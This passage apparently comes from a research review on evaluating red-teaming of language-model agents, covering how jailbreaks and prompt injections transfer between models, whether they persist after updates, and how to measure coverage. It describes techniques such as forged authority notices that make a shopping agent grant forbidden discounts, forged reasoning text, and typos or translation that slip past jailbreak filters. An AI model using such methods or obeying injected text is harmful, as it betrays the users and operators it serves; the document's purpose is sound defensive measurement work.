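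Some of the transfer may simply reflect how the testers worked. Participants in the Arena could find an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which Dziemian and colleagues say may inflate the transfer results. For example, a participant might break Gemini, try the same text on GPT-5 and finally get it past Opus. The organisers may record this as an attack on Opus, so if it is later tested on Gemini and works, it would count as transfer from Opus even though it was written for Gemini.

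Copying could also create some of the asymmetry. People presumably tried their best attacks on the models that resisted longest, so the 44 attacks from Opus may have already worked many times on other models before anyone tried them on Opus. If their logs show the order in which each participant tried the models, the organisers could check this by measuring transfer only to models that the participant hadn't yet attacked with that text.

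Copying can't explain Angell and colleagues' results, because they ran one fixed set of jailbreaks on every model. Copying also makes no difference to the owner of a vulnerable agent, since a text that breaks ten models is a danger to all ten, regardless of the order in which its writer tried them. But it weakens the argument that transfer reveals a common flaw, because a persistent tester could have kept adding tricks to one text until it contained a different trick for each model.

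### Failures to transfer

Early results suggested that automated attacks transferred easily between models. Cai and colleagues recount that strings of characters optimised on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45 percent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they did not transfer consistently. Models trained on people's preferences between replies were extremely resistant to strings optimised on other models, and strings optimised on them didn't transfer to others either. Models that had learned safety only by imitating example replies were much easier to break. A string that worked on one of these models for some requests often worked on it for unrelated requests too, but didn't transfer to other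 models.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on models that take an image along with text. They adjusted the pixels of an image until it made a model answer all sorts of harmful requests, and this worked on every model they attacked. The images had almost no effect on other models from a collection of more than 40. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but not a ninth. Transfer was no better when the original and new models shared a language model or the component that processes images.

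The attacks did transfer between nearly identical models. One image scored about 87.5 percent for harmful and helpful answers on the model it was made for. On three models built from the same parts but trained on additional data, it raised the score from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Training the original model for longer weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40 percent with the attack and 30 percent without it. Attacking eight models closely related to a target at the same time brought the target's score almost to its maximum, except for one target whose training had been split into two stages.

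Like Angell and colleagues' results, these suggest that similarity between models matters, but here the models had to be far more alike than text jailbreaks seem to require. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains this by proposing that attacks can transfer when they target the input, which all models share, but not when they target a model's internal representations. An optimised image may act like an attack on internal representations, because each model learns its own way of converting images into a form its language component can use. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that a serious effort mostly failed to find transferable image attacks, but they don't claim such attacks are impossible.

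*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that text jailbreaks work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful words in a request. In its example, an optimised string made up 63 percent of what the source model treated as important in the prompt, but only 35 percent for the target model, which could then recognise the request as harmful.

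The competitions only partly support the idea that optimised strings and images transfer worse than attacks people write in ordinary language. The idea is plausible because optimised attacks closely fit one model's peculiarities, but people wrote the 276 attacks that broke Qwen, and these almost never worked on the most robust Claude models. A fair comparison would have to start from equally strong attacks of both kinds on the same source model.

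### What the shop's tester can expect

Her notice is most likely to work on a competitor's agent built on the same model as the first shop's, since the two have identical internal representations. But that agent has its own system prompt, and Park and colleagues found that harmless changes to a system prompt could make a jailbreak far more or less effective. The next most likely target is an agent built on another model from the same developer, since models from the same developer showed similarities in the 2025 challenge. For unrelated models, she mainly needs to know how robust her own shop's agent is compared with the others. If it is one of the weaker ones, her notice could easily fail on every strong one.

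She might send the notice, unchanged, to a competitor's agent in ten fresh sessions and succeed in three, compared with seven out of ten on her own shop's agent. Ten tries on each agent are too few to show that the attack really works less often on the competitor's.

A transfer rate is a property of a set of attacks, so her result would not be one either. She and her colleague have four successful notices between them, three of them her colleague's. If two of the four also worked on the competitor's agent, the measured transfer rate would be 50 percent, which is compatible with a true rate of anything from 7 to 93 percent. At her colleague's success rate of 3 in 20, they would have to write about 290 notices to get as many successes as the Arena has for Opus.

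She can warn the other shops without waiting for that, by sending them the notice and a description of the technique. Each shop can then try the exact text in ten sessions, followed by a few versions with its own name, limit and message format.

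## Whether findings last as models are updated and replaced

A year after the tester files her report, the shop moves its agent to a newer model. She resends the forged notice that used to work in seven sessions out of ten, and it fails in all ten new sessions. If its success rate were still 70 percent, ten straight failures would happen about six times in a million, so something has changed. But she tested only one text, so the result doesn't show that forged notices in general no longer work on the agent.

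### Three reasons an old attack stops working

If a message that imitates authority fails on a new system, a filter or a round of training may be making the system refuse only that message and close copies. The system may instead resist any message that imitates authority. Or the underlying weakness may be gone, in which case every technique that exploits it will fail.

The tester can find out which of these has happened by varying the attack. She can reword the notice but keep its structure. She can write new instances of the technique, such as a message that poses as a reply from the warehouse database. She can try a different technique that exploits the same weakness, such as forging an earlier conversation in which the agent agreed to the discount. She can also put a harmless request inside the old notice, such as one for a 10 percent discount, which the shop's rules allow. If the agent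 refuses that, it is reacting to the notice rather than the request.

| Test on the new agent | Text recognised | Technique resisted | Weakness gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notice | fails | fails | fails |
| Harmless request inside the original notice | refused | granted | granted |
| Paraphrases of the notice | work | fail | fail |
| New messages that imitate authority | work | fail | fail |
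| Forged earlier conversation | works | works | fails |

Real results will often fall between these columns. For example, a filter that detects the notice's layout will stop paraphrases with the same layout but miss a message disguised as a database reply. The tester also needs an ordinary order as a control, because an agent with a broken ordering tool would pass all of these tests.

Three of her colleague's 20 notices worked on the old agent, which gives her a baseline for new ones. If he writes 20 more and none of them works, the technique has probably become less effective, because at the old success rate of 15 percent, all 20 would fail only 4 percent of the time. She can show that the techniques she knows for exploiting the weakness have stopped working, but not that the weakness is gone.

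### Community jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the best early example of this problem. The researchers collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped similar prompts into "communities". They tested prompts from the 11 major communities, and 129 from the smaller ones, on three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

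| Version (2023) | Plain questions | Major communities: average | Major communities: best prompts | Smaller communities: average | Smaller communities: best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The jailbreaks worked almost as well after the June update as before it, but in November about 71 percent of the prompts from major communities fell below a 10 percent success rate. The model still answered the forbidden questions as often as before when they were asked without a jailbreak, mostly because many of them concerned topics it seldom refused, such as political lobbying or financial advice. In November, a forbidden question was therefore much less likely to get an answer with an old jailbreak than without one.

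Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as what one plus one equals, inside the prompts that had stopped working, and the November version refused those too. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks. Three prompts from the smaller communities still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, perhaps because OpenAI had never come across them.

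The researchers then altered the prompts from the major communities. Typos in 5 percent of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3 to 38.8 percent. Translation into Chinese and back raised it to 34.4 percent, and paraphrasing by a language model raised it to about 37 percent. With typos in 10 percent of the words, the best prompts reached 85.7 percent. Since a few misspellings could defeat the safeguard, it was reacting largely to the prompts' exact wording.

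However, even the highest of these averages was slightly below the 41.6 percent for plain questions, so altering a typical prompt mostly removed the penalty for using it but did not restore its old advantage. Only the best prompts clearly did better than asking plainly. The averages may also overstate how much the alterations helped, because it took between seven and ten altered versions of a typical prompt to find one that beat the original. If the published rates come from the versions that did, selection accounts for some of the increase.

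Sending the same altered prompts to the June version would have provided the missing control. If they had succeeded 65 percent of the time there, that would show that the November version's resistance extended beyond the exact wording of the original prompts. If they had succeeded only 39 percent of the time, that would show that the alterations had made the prompts less effective.

Some of the most effective prompts had been online for a long time, the oldest for more than 240 days. This is evidence that people kept sharing them, but people may share a prompt long after it stops working.

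### Updates behind an unchanged name

Developers often sell access to a model under a general name, and can change which version the name refers to. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. (This comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, whose baseline Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, was later renamed JailbreakRadar.) On 16 February 2024, the name "GPT-3.5" switched from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. All the attacks then became less successful except PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt in response to the target's replies. Jailbreaks written by people stopped working almost entirely, as did most attacks that disguise the request by encoding or translating it. TAP and GPTFuzz, two other automated methods that generate new prompts,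 remained fairly effective.

PAIR still works on the new model, but this is evidence only about the method. PAIR can write new prompts for the new model, so the prompts it found in January may have stopped working.

On GPT-4, success rates barely changed, with small declines for only two attacks. The name "GPT-4" referred to the same version throughout, so the test was closer to a series of reruns than to a test of persistence, and it provides little evidence that findings last longer on stronger models. Chu and colleagues attribute the small fluctuations to minor updates, though chance could also produce them.

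Results for three generations of small Llama models show that attacks can also become more effective over time. These models are open, so they don't change after release.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a popular human-written jailbreak | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search on a suffix | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| Encoding combined with instructions on how to answer | 6% | 15% | 21% |
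| Plain question | 31% | 39% | 39% |

The increases probably occurred because newer models are better at reading Zulu and encoded text. Chu and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-4, whose greater ability gives attackers more ways to disguise a request. A tester who discards every attack that fails on today's model may therefore lose some that would work on the next one.

Attackers also change their prompts over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and ran it on prompts from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. This measures how much the wording of jailbreaks changed, not whether the new ones worked on any model. It may understate the change, because many of the prompts came from archived pages of a jailbreak website and were sampled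 by popularity, so popular older jailbreaks kept reappearing.

When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, it missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks instead of 4 percent, while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. They point out that a developer can retrain such a detector far more often than the model behind it. If the shop's agent has one, an attack can stop working within a week even though the model hasn't changed, and the most likely explanation is that the detector now recognises the text.

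### The judges behind the early results

Both early studies used a language model to decide which attacks had succeeded. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both sets of grading instructions on 330 replies that did not contain a stock refusal. People had labelled each reply according to whether it fully answered the harmful question. The instructions from Shen and colleagues identified none of the 73 real successes. Those from Chu and colleagues identified 72, but also counted 233 of the 257 failures as successes.

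This casts doubt on the size of the published rates, but much less on the declines. The test left out plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge, and the November version of GPT-3.5 mostly refused. The new test also used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, whereas Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 and found that it agreed with human labels on 95 percent of 640 randomly chosen replies. But a judge that is too generous would miss an update that made a model give useless answers instead of refusing.

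### Old attacks on newer models

Huang and colleagues also ran one fixed set of attacks on models of different ages. They used 11 jailbreak methods to turn 60 harmful questions into 660 attacks, and sent these to four Llama and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within a single model family. The researchers take this as a sign that safety training has improved.

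The set-up favours the newer models, though. The researchers built the attacks with Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, both much older than the newest models in the test. Methods such as PAIR normally adapt to the model they are attacking, but here they couldn't adapt to the other models. The experiment is good evidence that stored attacks lose their effect over successive generations, but it can't show how well the same methods would work if they were run afresh on each model.

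Model size also complicates the trend. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models because those models could not follow a complicated jailbreak and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies. Their judge was a small model that they had trained on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini and checked on replies from GPT-4o-mini, so its accuracy on newer models' replies is less certain.

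The Arena provides a comparison between a commercial model and its direct successor. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 saved attacks, 45 percent succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The comparison slightly favours Gemini 3 Pro, because 344 of the attacks were chosen for having broken Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for having broken Gemini 3 Pro.

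About 1,206 attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if these included all 344 of its own, the other 2,335 attacks would still have succeeded 37 percent of the time. About 429 attacks succeeded on Gemini 3 Pro, so the success rate for those same 2,335 was at most 18 percent. They therefore succeeded no more than half as often on the newer model, and the 344 attacks explain only a small part of the difference.

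Copying attacks between models may add to the bias, since attacks saved from other models may partly reflect practice on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had practised on Gemini 3 Pro. The result shows that Gemini 3 Pro resists old attacks better, but people attacking it directly for three weeks might still find many new ones. For an attacker, 16 percent is also a lot, because it means that more than 400 texts worked on a model their writers had never been able to test.

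A strict persistence rate would use only the 344 attacks that broke Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like a transfer rate, it should be compared with how often the same attacks succeed when rerun on the original model.

### A newer model that did worse

Running new attacks on successive models tests whether newer models are harder to break, rather than whether earlier findings still hold. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests each, using two automated methods. In the tree search (TAP), an attacker model tries several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones. In the persuasion attack (PAP), the attacker model rewrites the request once, using a strategy such as an appeal to authority, without seeing any reply. Five models from different companies judged each apparent success, which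 counted only if at least four agreed.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

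Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, was the least robust of the three. The last two rows help explain why. Fable 5 often returned nothing, which accounts for much of its advantage under tree search. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 even when only attempts that got a reply are counted.

The second round of testing, on Fable 5.1, also used a newer model to write the attacks, so part of the increase may be due to a better attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should raise the success rates of both methods about equally, whereas the increase was concentrated in persuasion. However, the newer attacker could be especially good at writing persuasive text. Running it against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so. He considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain.

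The judging rule matters less when comparing the two Fable models. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate whether one judge's vote was enough or all five had to agree, and its gap with Fable 5.1 widened as the rule became stricter. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reliable because Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

The decline was also uneven. Tree-search attacks on child safety succeeded 10.2 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 5.5 percent on Fable 5.1, while the success rate of persuasion attacks on economic and other crimes rose from 0.5 to 15.7 percent. An update can make one attack less effective and another more effective, so a tester can't infer from a higher version number that an old finding no longer holds. A tester who saw persuasion fail in 7,793 of 7,826 attempts on Fable 5 might reasonably have stopped testing it just before it became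 effective again.

### The history of forged reasoning text

The most successful strategy in the Arena was forged reasoning, in which an attacker plants text for the model to mistake for its own reasoning. This strategy closely resembles the forged system instructions that were common in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge, but it imitates the model instead of the developer.

Forged reasoning's 4.3 percent success rate there comes from 13,878 attempts. Attempts used about four strategies on average, so these successes can't be attributed to forged reasoning alone. Most of the models ran with their own reasoning switched off, and Dziemian and colleagues say it is unclear whether the strategy works as well when it is on.

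OpenAI came across the same technique through GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injections. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, an early version of GPT-Red used forged reasoning to fool GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3, and the technique now works less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

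The 4.3 percent and 95 percent figures are compatible. The Arena's figure covers every attempt by participants of varying skill on 13 models, and most scenarios also required them to hide the attack from the user. OpenAI's figure is for a method that its attacker had already found to work on one model.

The drop from 95 to below 10 percent is the largest for any single technique discussed here, and it followed training aimed at that kind of attack. If OpenAI reused the old attack texts to test the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol may only have learned to recognise them. If GPT-Red wrote new ones, the model resists the technique, at least as GPT-Red uses it. Help Net Security also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, but a model trained against an attacker can be expected to do well against it. A stronger test would use forged reasoning written by people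 who had no part in the training.

Neither figure shows whether the weakness is gone. If the weakness is a general failure to track who wrote what, forged tool results or conversation history may still exploit it, and the tester would have to try those separately.

### Models that nobody can test any more

Several of these comparisons require both the old model and the new one. If a paraphrase fails on the new model, researchers have to try it on the old model to learn whether the new model resists it or the paraphrase never worked. Outsiders can no longer do this once a vendor withdraws a commercial model. For instance, the missing control for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 requires access to the June version.

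Open models don't have this problem. Huang and colleagues could still build attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2026, three years after its release. Records of attacks can also survive. Piet and colleagues recovered jailbreaks from archived copies of a website that had closed. But an archived transcript only shows what a model did in response to the messages someone happened to send.

A successful attack on a model that has since been withdrawn still shows that the attack could work on that model. But if nobody measured how often it succeeded on reruns while the model was available, that rate will stay unknown. So before the shop's old agent is withdrawn, the tester should run everything she may later want to compare, including the original notice in more sessions, a set of paraphrases, several new instances of the technique, and the control without a notice.

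### Stored attacks as regression tests

In regression testing, software engineers keep a test for each fault they fix and run it on every new version, in case a later change brings the fault back. A stored attack can serve the same purpose. It takes few resources to run, needs no skilled attacker, and gives every version exactly the same input.

If the forged notice works on the new agent, the shop knows that it still has the problem, whatever else has changed. A failure is harder to interpret, because any of the reasons old attacks stop working could explain it. Dziemian and colleagues write that adaptive attackers have easily bypassed defences with reported attack success rates of 0 percent.

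Stored attacks can also make a new version look safer when it only has different faults. Suppose two versions of an agent are equally vulnerable, but to different attacks. A red team collects 100 attacks on each version and runs all 200 on both, with these results.

| | Successes on the old version | Successes on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks found on the old version | 50 | 20 |
| 100 attacks found on the new version | 20 | 50 |

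A team that has only the first row will report that the success rate fell from 50 to 20 percent, but the second row shows an equal change in the opposite direction. To fill in the second row, somebody has to attack the new version from scratch, with similar effort and skill. Even then, the table only shows how well attacks carry over between the versions, so the team must also compare how many attempts each success took. The Arena's organisers plan to repeat their competition regularly with new scenarios and models, which would provide such attacks.

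A more useful regression set for the shop would therefore include the notices that once worked, paraphrases of them, some attacks that failed only because the old model couldn't follow them, and harmless requests in the same wording. The harmless requests would show whether the agent has started refusing everything that looks like a notice. For each new version, the tester's colleague would also write 20 new notices from the description of the technique.

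A developer needs examples of an attack to train a model against it, but after that training, those examples are a poor test of whether the technique still works. The tester can randomly split her paraphrases of the attack, send half to the developer and withhold the rest. If both halves worked equally well on the old model, and only the withheld half works on the new one, the developer has blocked the texts it received without blocking the technique.

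## How much of the space of possible failures a red team has examined

The shop's manager wants to know whether the agent was tested thoroughly. The tester can tell him that she sent 1,000 messages and recorded six forbidden sales, but neither number measures coverage. For that, she needs a list of what she could have tested, so that she can calculate the share she did test.

### Coverage of behaviours, techniques and settings

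Testers could measure coverage of the shopping agent against at least three lists. Coverage of behaviours is the share of listed forbidden outcomes that testers tried to cause, such as an excessive discount or a leaked home address. Coverage of techniques is the share of listed attack methods that they tried. Coverage of deployment settings is the share of listed situations in which they attacked the agent, such as a customer chat or a product review that the agent reads.

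Suppose the shop lists ten behaviours, six techniques and four settings. The tester uses forged notices in the chat to try to elicit all ten behaviours. Her colleague tries all six techniques in the chat, but only to get the discount.

| | Tester | Colleague | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Techniques | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Settings | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
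| Combinations | 10 of 240 | 6 of 240 | 15 of 240 |

Together they have covered every behaviour and every technique, but they have tried only 6 percent of the combinations. For example, neither has planted a forged conversation in a product review to get a customer's address, so their results don't show what would happen if someone did.

Trying a combination once barely tests it, since an attack that works 5 percent of the time will usually fail ten times in a row. The tester should therefore report how many times she tried each combination, and list her attempts separately from her successes.

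The set of all possible inputs is useless as a denominator, even though it looks more objective. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different messages of 100 tokens. Any red team examines effectively none of them, and that would still be true if it sent a million times as many messages. Nearly all of the possible messages are gibberish, but excluding those doesn't help, because nobody can count the rest, and much of the rest would differ only by a comma. A share of inputs would also give every message the same weight, even though attackers choose which messages to send.

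The coverage figure depends on who writes the list of possible failures. A red team could improve its figure by deleting the items it hasn't tested. Even an honest list omits failures that nobody has thought of, so 100 percent coverage means only that the red team tested every item on it.

### Behaviours and techniques in the Arena

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organisers' scenarios serve as the list of behaviours. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues call the share of scenarios broken "coverage", but it measures attackers' success, which depends on both how thoroughly they searched and how well the model resists attack. Opus may handle the other 24 scenarios well, or too few people may have seriously attacked it in them.

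The measure also stops distinguishing between models once attackers succeed everywhere. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, attackers broke all 22 models on every target behaviour, so the share was 100 percent for every model. Limiting the number of tries restores some of the differences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that when the organisers replayed their saved attacks, one query per behaviour broke between 20 and 60 percent of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, most models were close to 100 percent.

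The Arena's list of strategies came from the attacks themselves. A language model labelled each attack with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 labels. Software then grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their descriptions. Another model condensed the clusters into a short list, and the researchers checked it by hand and settled on 27 strategies.

This list can't be used to measure the coverage of the competition that produced it, because it contains only techniques that the participants used. Another red team could measure its own coverage against the list, but the result would depend on how finely the list divides techniques. A team that had used 20 techniques would have covered 74 percent of the final list but about 2 percent of the 1,000 clusters.

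Participants also divided their effort very unevenly among the 27 strategies. They used emotional manipulation in only 1,152 attempts, compared with 138,511 in which they argued that the harmful action had a legitimate reason. That is an average of fewer than three attempts at emotional manipulation per combination of model and scenario. It had the lowest success rate of any strategy, at 1.6 percent, but with so few attempts, participants may have missed scenarios in which it works well.

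Results from one setting are a poor guide to others. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the three most successful techniques for each of three kinds of agent: those that use tools, those that write code and those that operate a computer through its screen. Only one technique, which hides a harmful command in a chain of harmless ones, appeared in more than one top three. Success rates also differed by setting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.9 percent of attempts succeeded in the tool scenarios and 16.2 percent in the computer scenarios, so a team that tested only tool use would have underestimated the success rate in the computer scenarios by nearly half.

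The earlier challenge found a still larger gap between attack routes, with average success rates of 5.7 percent for direct attacks and 27.1 percent for indirect ones. These are presumably averages over models or behaviours, since only about 3.3 percent of all attempts succeeded. A company that tests its agent only by chatting with it could easily miss the more dangerous indirect route.

### Success curves that don't flatten

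A red team that is running out of failures to find should succeed less often. Dziemian and colleagues plotted cumulative successes against attempts for each model in the Arena, and every curve rose in a nearly straight line until the competition ended. Participants therefore succeeded about as often per attempt at the end as they had earlier, and more attempts of the same kind would probably have brought more successes.

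The curves don't show that the later successes were new. About 19,600 attempts were made on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 8.5 percent of them, nearly 1,700, succeeded. Those successes cover only 37 scenarios, so a curve that counted each scenario once would have flattened at 37 while the curve of successes kept rising. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack could be counted again if one word was changed.

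Several of the curves became steeper after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it. The curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 steepened when participants discovered templates that worked on many models. The competition also released its scenarios in two main waves, and the new scenarios in the second wave could have kept the curves straight even if participants were running out of ideas for the first.

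Even a curve that flattened would be ambiguous, because the testers might have found nearly everything, or they might have run out of ideas, time or interest while other people would have kept finding failures. This matters in the Arena because the competition's coverage is largely limited to the attacks that 50 people knew how to try. Those 50, the most active of the 464 participants, made about 88 percent of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes.

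A more useful curve would plot the number of different techniques that have succeeded, or the number of combinations of behaviour, technique and setting. To draw it, the organisers would have to decide when two successful attacks count as different.

### When two successes count as one

Suppose the shop's tester writes 300 versions of the notice that worked, changing the product and a few words each time, and every version leads to a forbidden sale. The tester has 300 findings if we count distinct texts, but only one if we count techniques.

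Between these extremes, researchers often group texts with similar embeddings and count the groups. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that both competitions used to find their universal templates. This method takes little computation and puts most lightly reworded texts in the same group. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, the groups for one shopping behaviour roughly matched broader attack strategies.

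*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that embedding similarity can either overstate or understate how much attacks differ. Names, email addresses and account numbers strongly affect an embedding, so two attacks that use the same trick on different tasks may look unrelated. Two texts can also work in the same way while sharing hardly any words, and a single text can combine several techniques. An attacker rewarded for variety can exploit all of this. RL-Hammer, a tool that trains a language model to write prompt injections, rewarded the model for making its attacks look different. The model earned the reward by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text, while the underlying strategy stayed the same.

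To count by technique, He and colleagues have a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. A mathematical procedure then reduces thousands of these descriptions to a dictionary of recurring techniques, so that each description can be approximated by combining a few entries. Another language model grades how fully the closest entries explain a new attack, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the researchers convert to a score from 0 to 1. The score should be near 1 for a reworded notice and near 0 for an attack that works in an unfamiliar way.

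Researchers have not yet agreed on a unit for measuring coverage. *AutoPI* (2026) describes another method, ASPIRE, that counts unique combinations of consequence, method and environment. It also notes that Google's red-teaming of Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but that Google has published neither its list of techniques nor any coverage numbers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a technique that counted as new was more than a rewording of an old one.

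### A larger collection that trained a weaker defence

He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks is more useful to a developer. They compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, both of which train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for each success. Each attacked the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282.

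The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection, and attacked both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. They used three methods that neither copy had been trained against: a fixed set of attacks with forged conversation markers, and two automated searches that rewrite an attack over about 250 tries. For each copy, they report the result of the most successful method. The attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection in 11.

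The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, which has the model imitate correct actions instead of rewarding it for good outcomes. They also tested the collection from their own tool, PIPETTE-Red, which receives an extra reward for successful attacks that its dictionary can't explain.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
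| Hijacked after reward training | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Hijacked after imitation training | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Attacks collected on Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reward training | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hijacked after imitation training | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The exception is imitation training on Qwen3-4B, where it did better by one task. On Llama the two collections are almost the same size, so those comparisons provide little evidence about whether a larger collection helps. That evidence has to come from the two Qwen comparisons, which gave opposite results, so the exception matters more than one result in four would suggest.

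The gap between 19 and 11 is by far the largest, but with 40 tasks each, a gap at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time if the two defences were equally good. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them. The rates therefore apply to known weak spots and are weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed in general. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 53 of 97 compared with 59 for the other copy, so it may have resisted some hijackings by doing less overall.

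He and colleagues suspect that PISmith applied a few techniques to more and more tasks. To check, at successive points in each tool's run, they built a dictionary from its successful attacks so far and measured how well that dictionary explained the unfamiliar attacks with forged markers. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals and sometimes fell, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60.

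This supports their explanation, but the measure has problems. Adding to a collection can't remove techniques from it, so a falling score must partly reflect something other than coverage. The researchers suggest that frequent repetition may crowd rarer techniques out of the dictionary. They have not checked the grading model against human judgement, and acknowledge that poor coverage may not be the only cause of the weaker defence.

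A large collection isn't harmful in itself, since PIPETTE-Red collected the most attacks on both models and produced the best defence in all four comparisons. But the number of successes is a poor guide to how varied a tool's findings are. This is probably true of human red-teamers too, since the crowdworkers who reused one template because Anthropic paid them by the task had the same incentive as an automated tool rewarded for each success.

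### Estimating what testers have yet to find

A red team can estimate how much it has missed without knowing how many techniques exist. The method comes from wartime code-breaking. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). It estimates what statisticians call the missing mass, the probability that the next item drawn will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out formally, is

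missing mass ≈ number of items whose kind appears exactly once / total number of items.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team has 200 successful attacks on the shop's agent. It sorts them by technique and finds 12 techniques that each appear only once. The estimate is 12/200, so about 6 percent of further successes should use a technique the team hasn't seen.

This works because an attack picked at random from the 200 has a 6 percent chance of being one of the 12, the only attacks whose technique does not appear among the other 199. If the attacks are independent draws from one source, the next success has about the same chance of using a new technique.

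The 6 percent is a share of future successes, so it doesn't mean the team has found 94 percent of all techniques. The techniques it hasn't found could be a single one that accounts for 6 percent of successes or 600 that each account for 0.01 percent, and one of them could be the most harmful of all. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides techniques. If it counted each variant of a forged notice separately, 80 of the 200 successes might be the only ones of their kind, and the estimate would be 40 percent.

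The estimate is also imprecise with only 200 successes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on the error that holds however common or rare the different kinds are. For 200 items and 95 percent confidence, one term of that bound alone is about 15 percentage points. The typical error is probably much smaller, but the bound by itself can't rule out a missing mass well above 6 percent.

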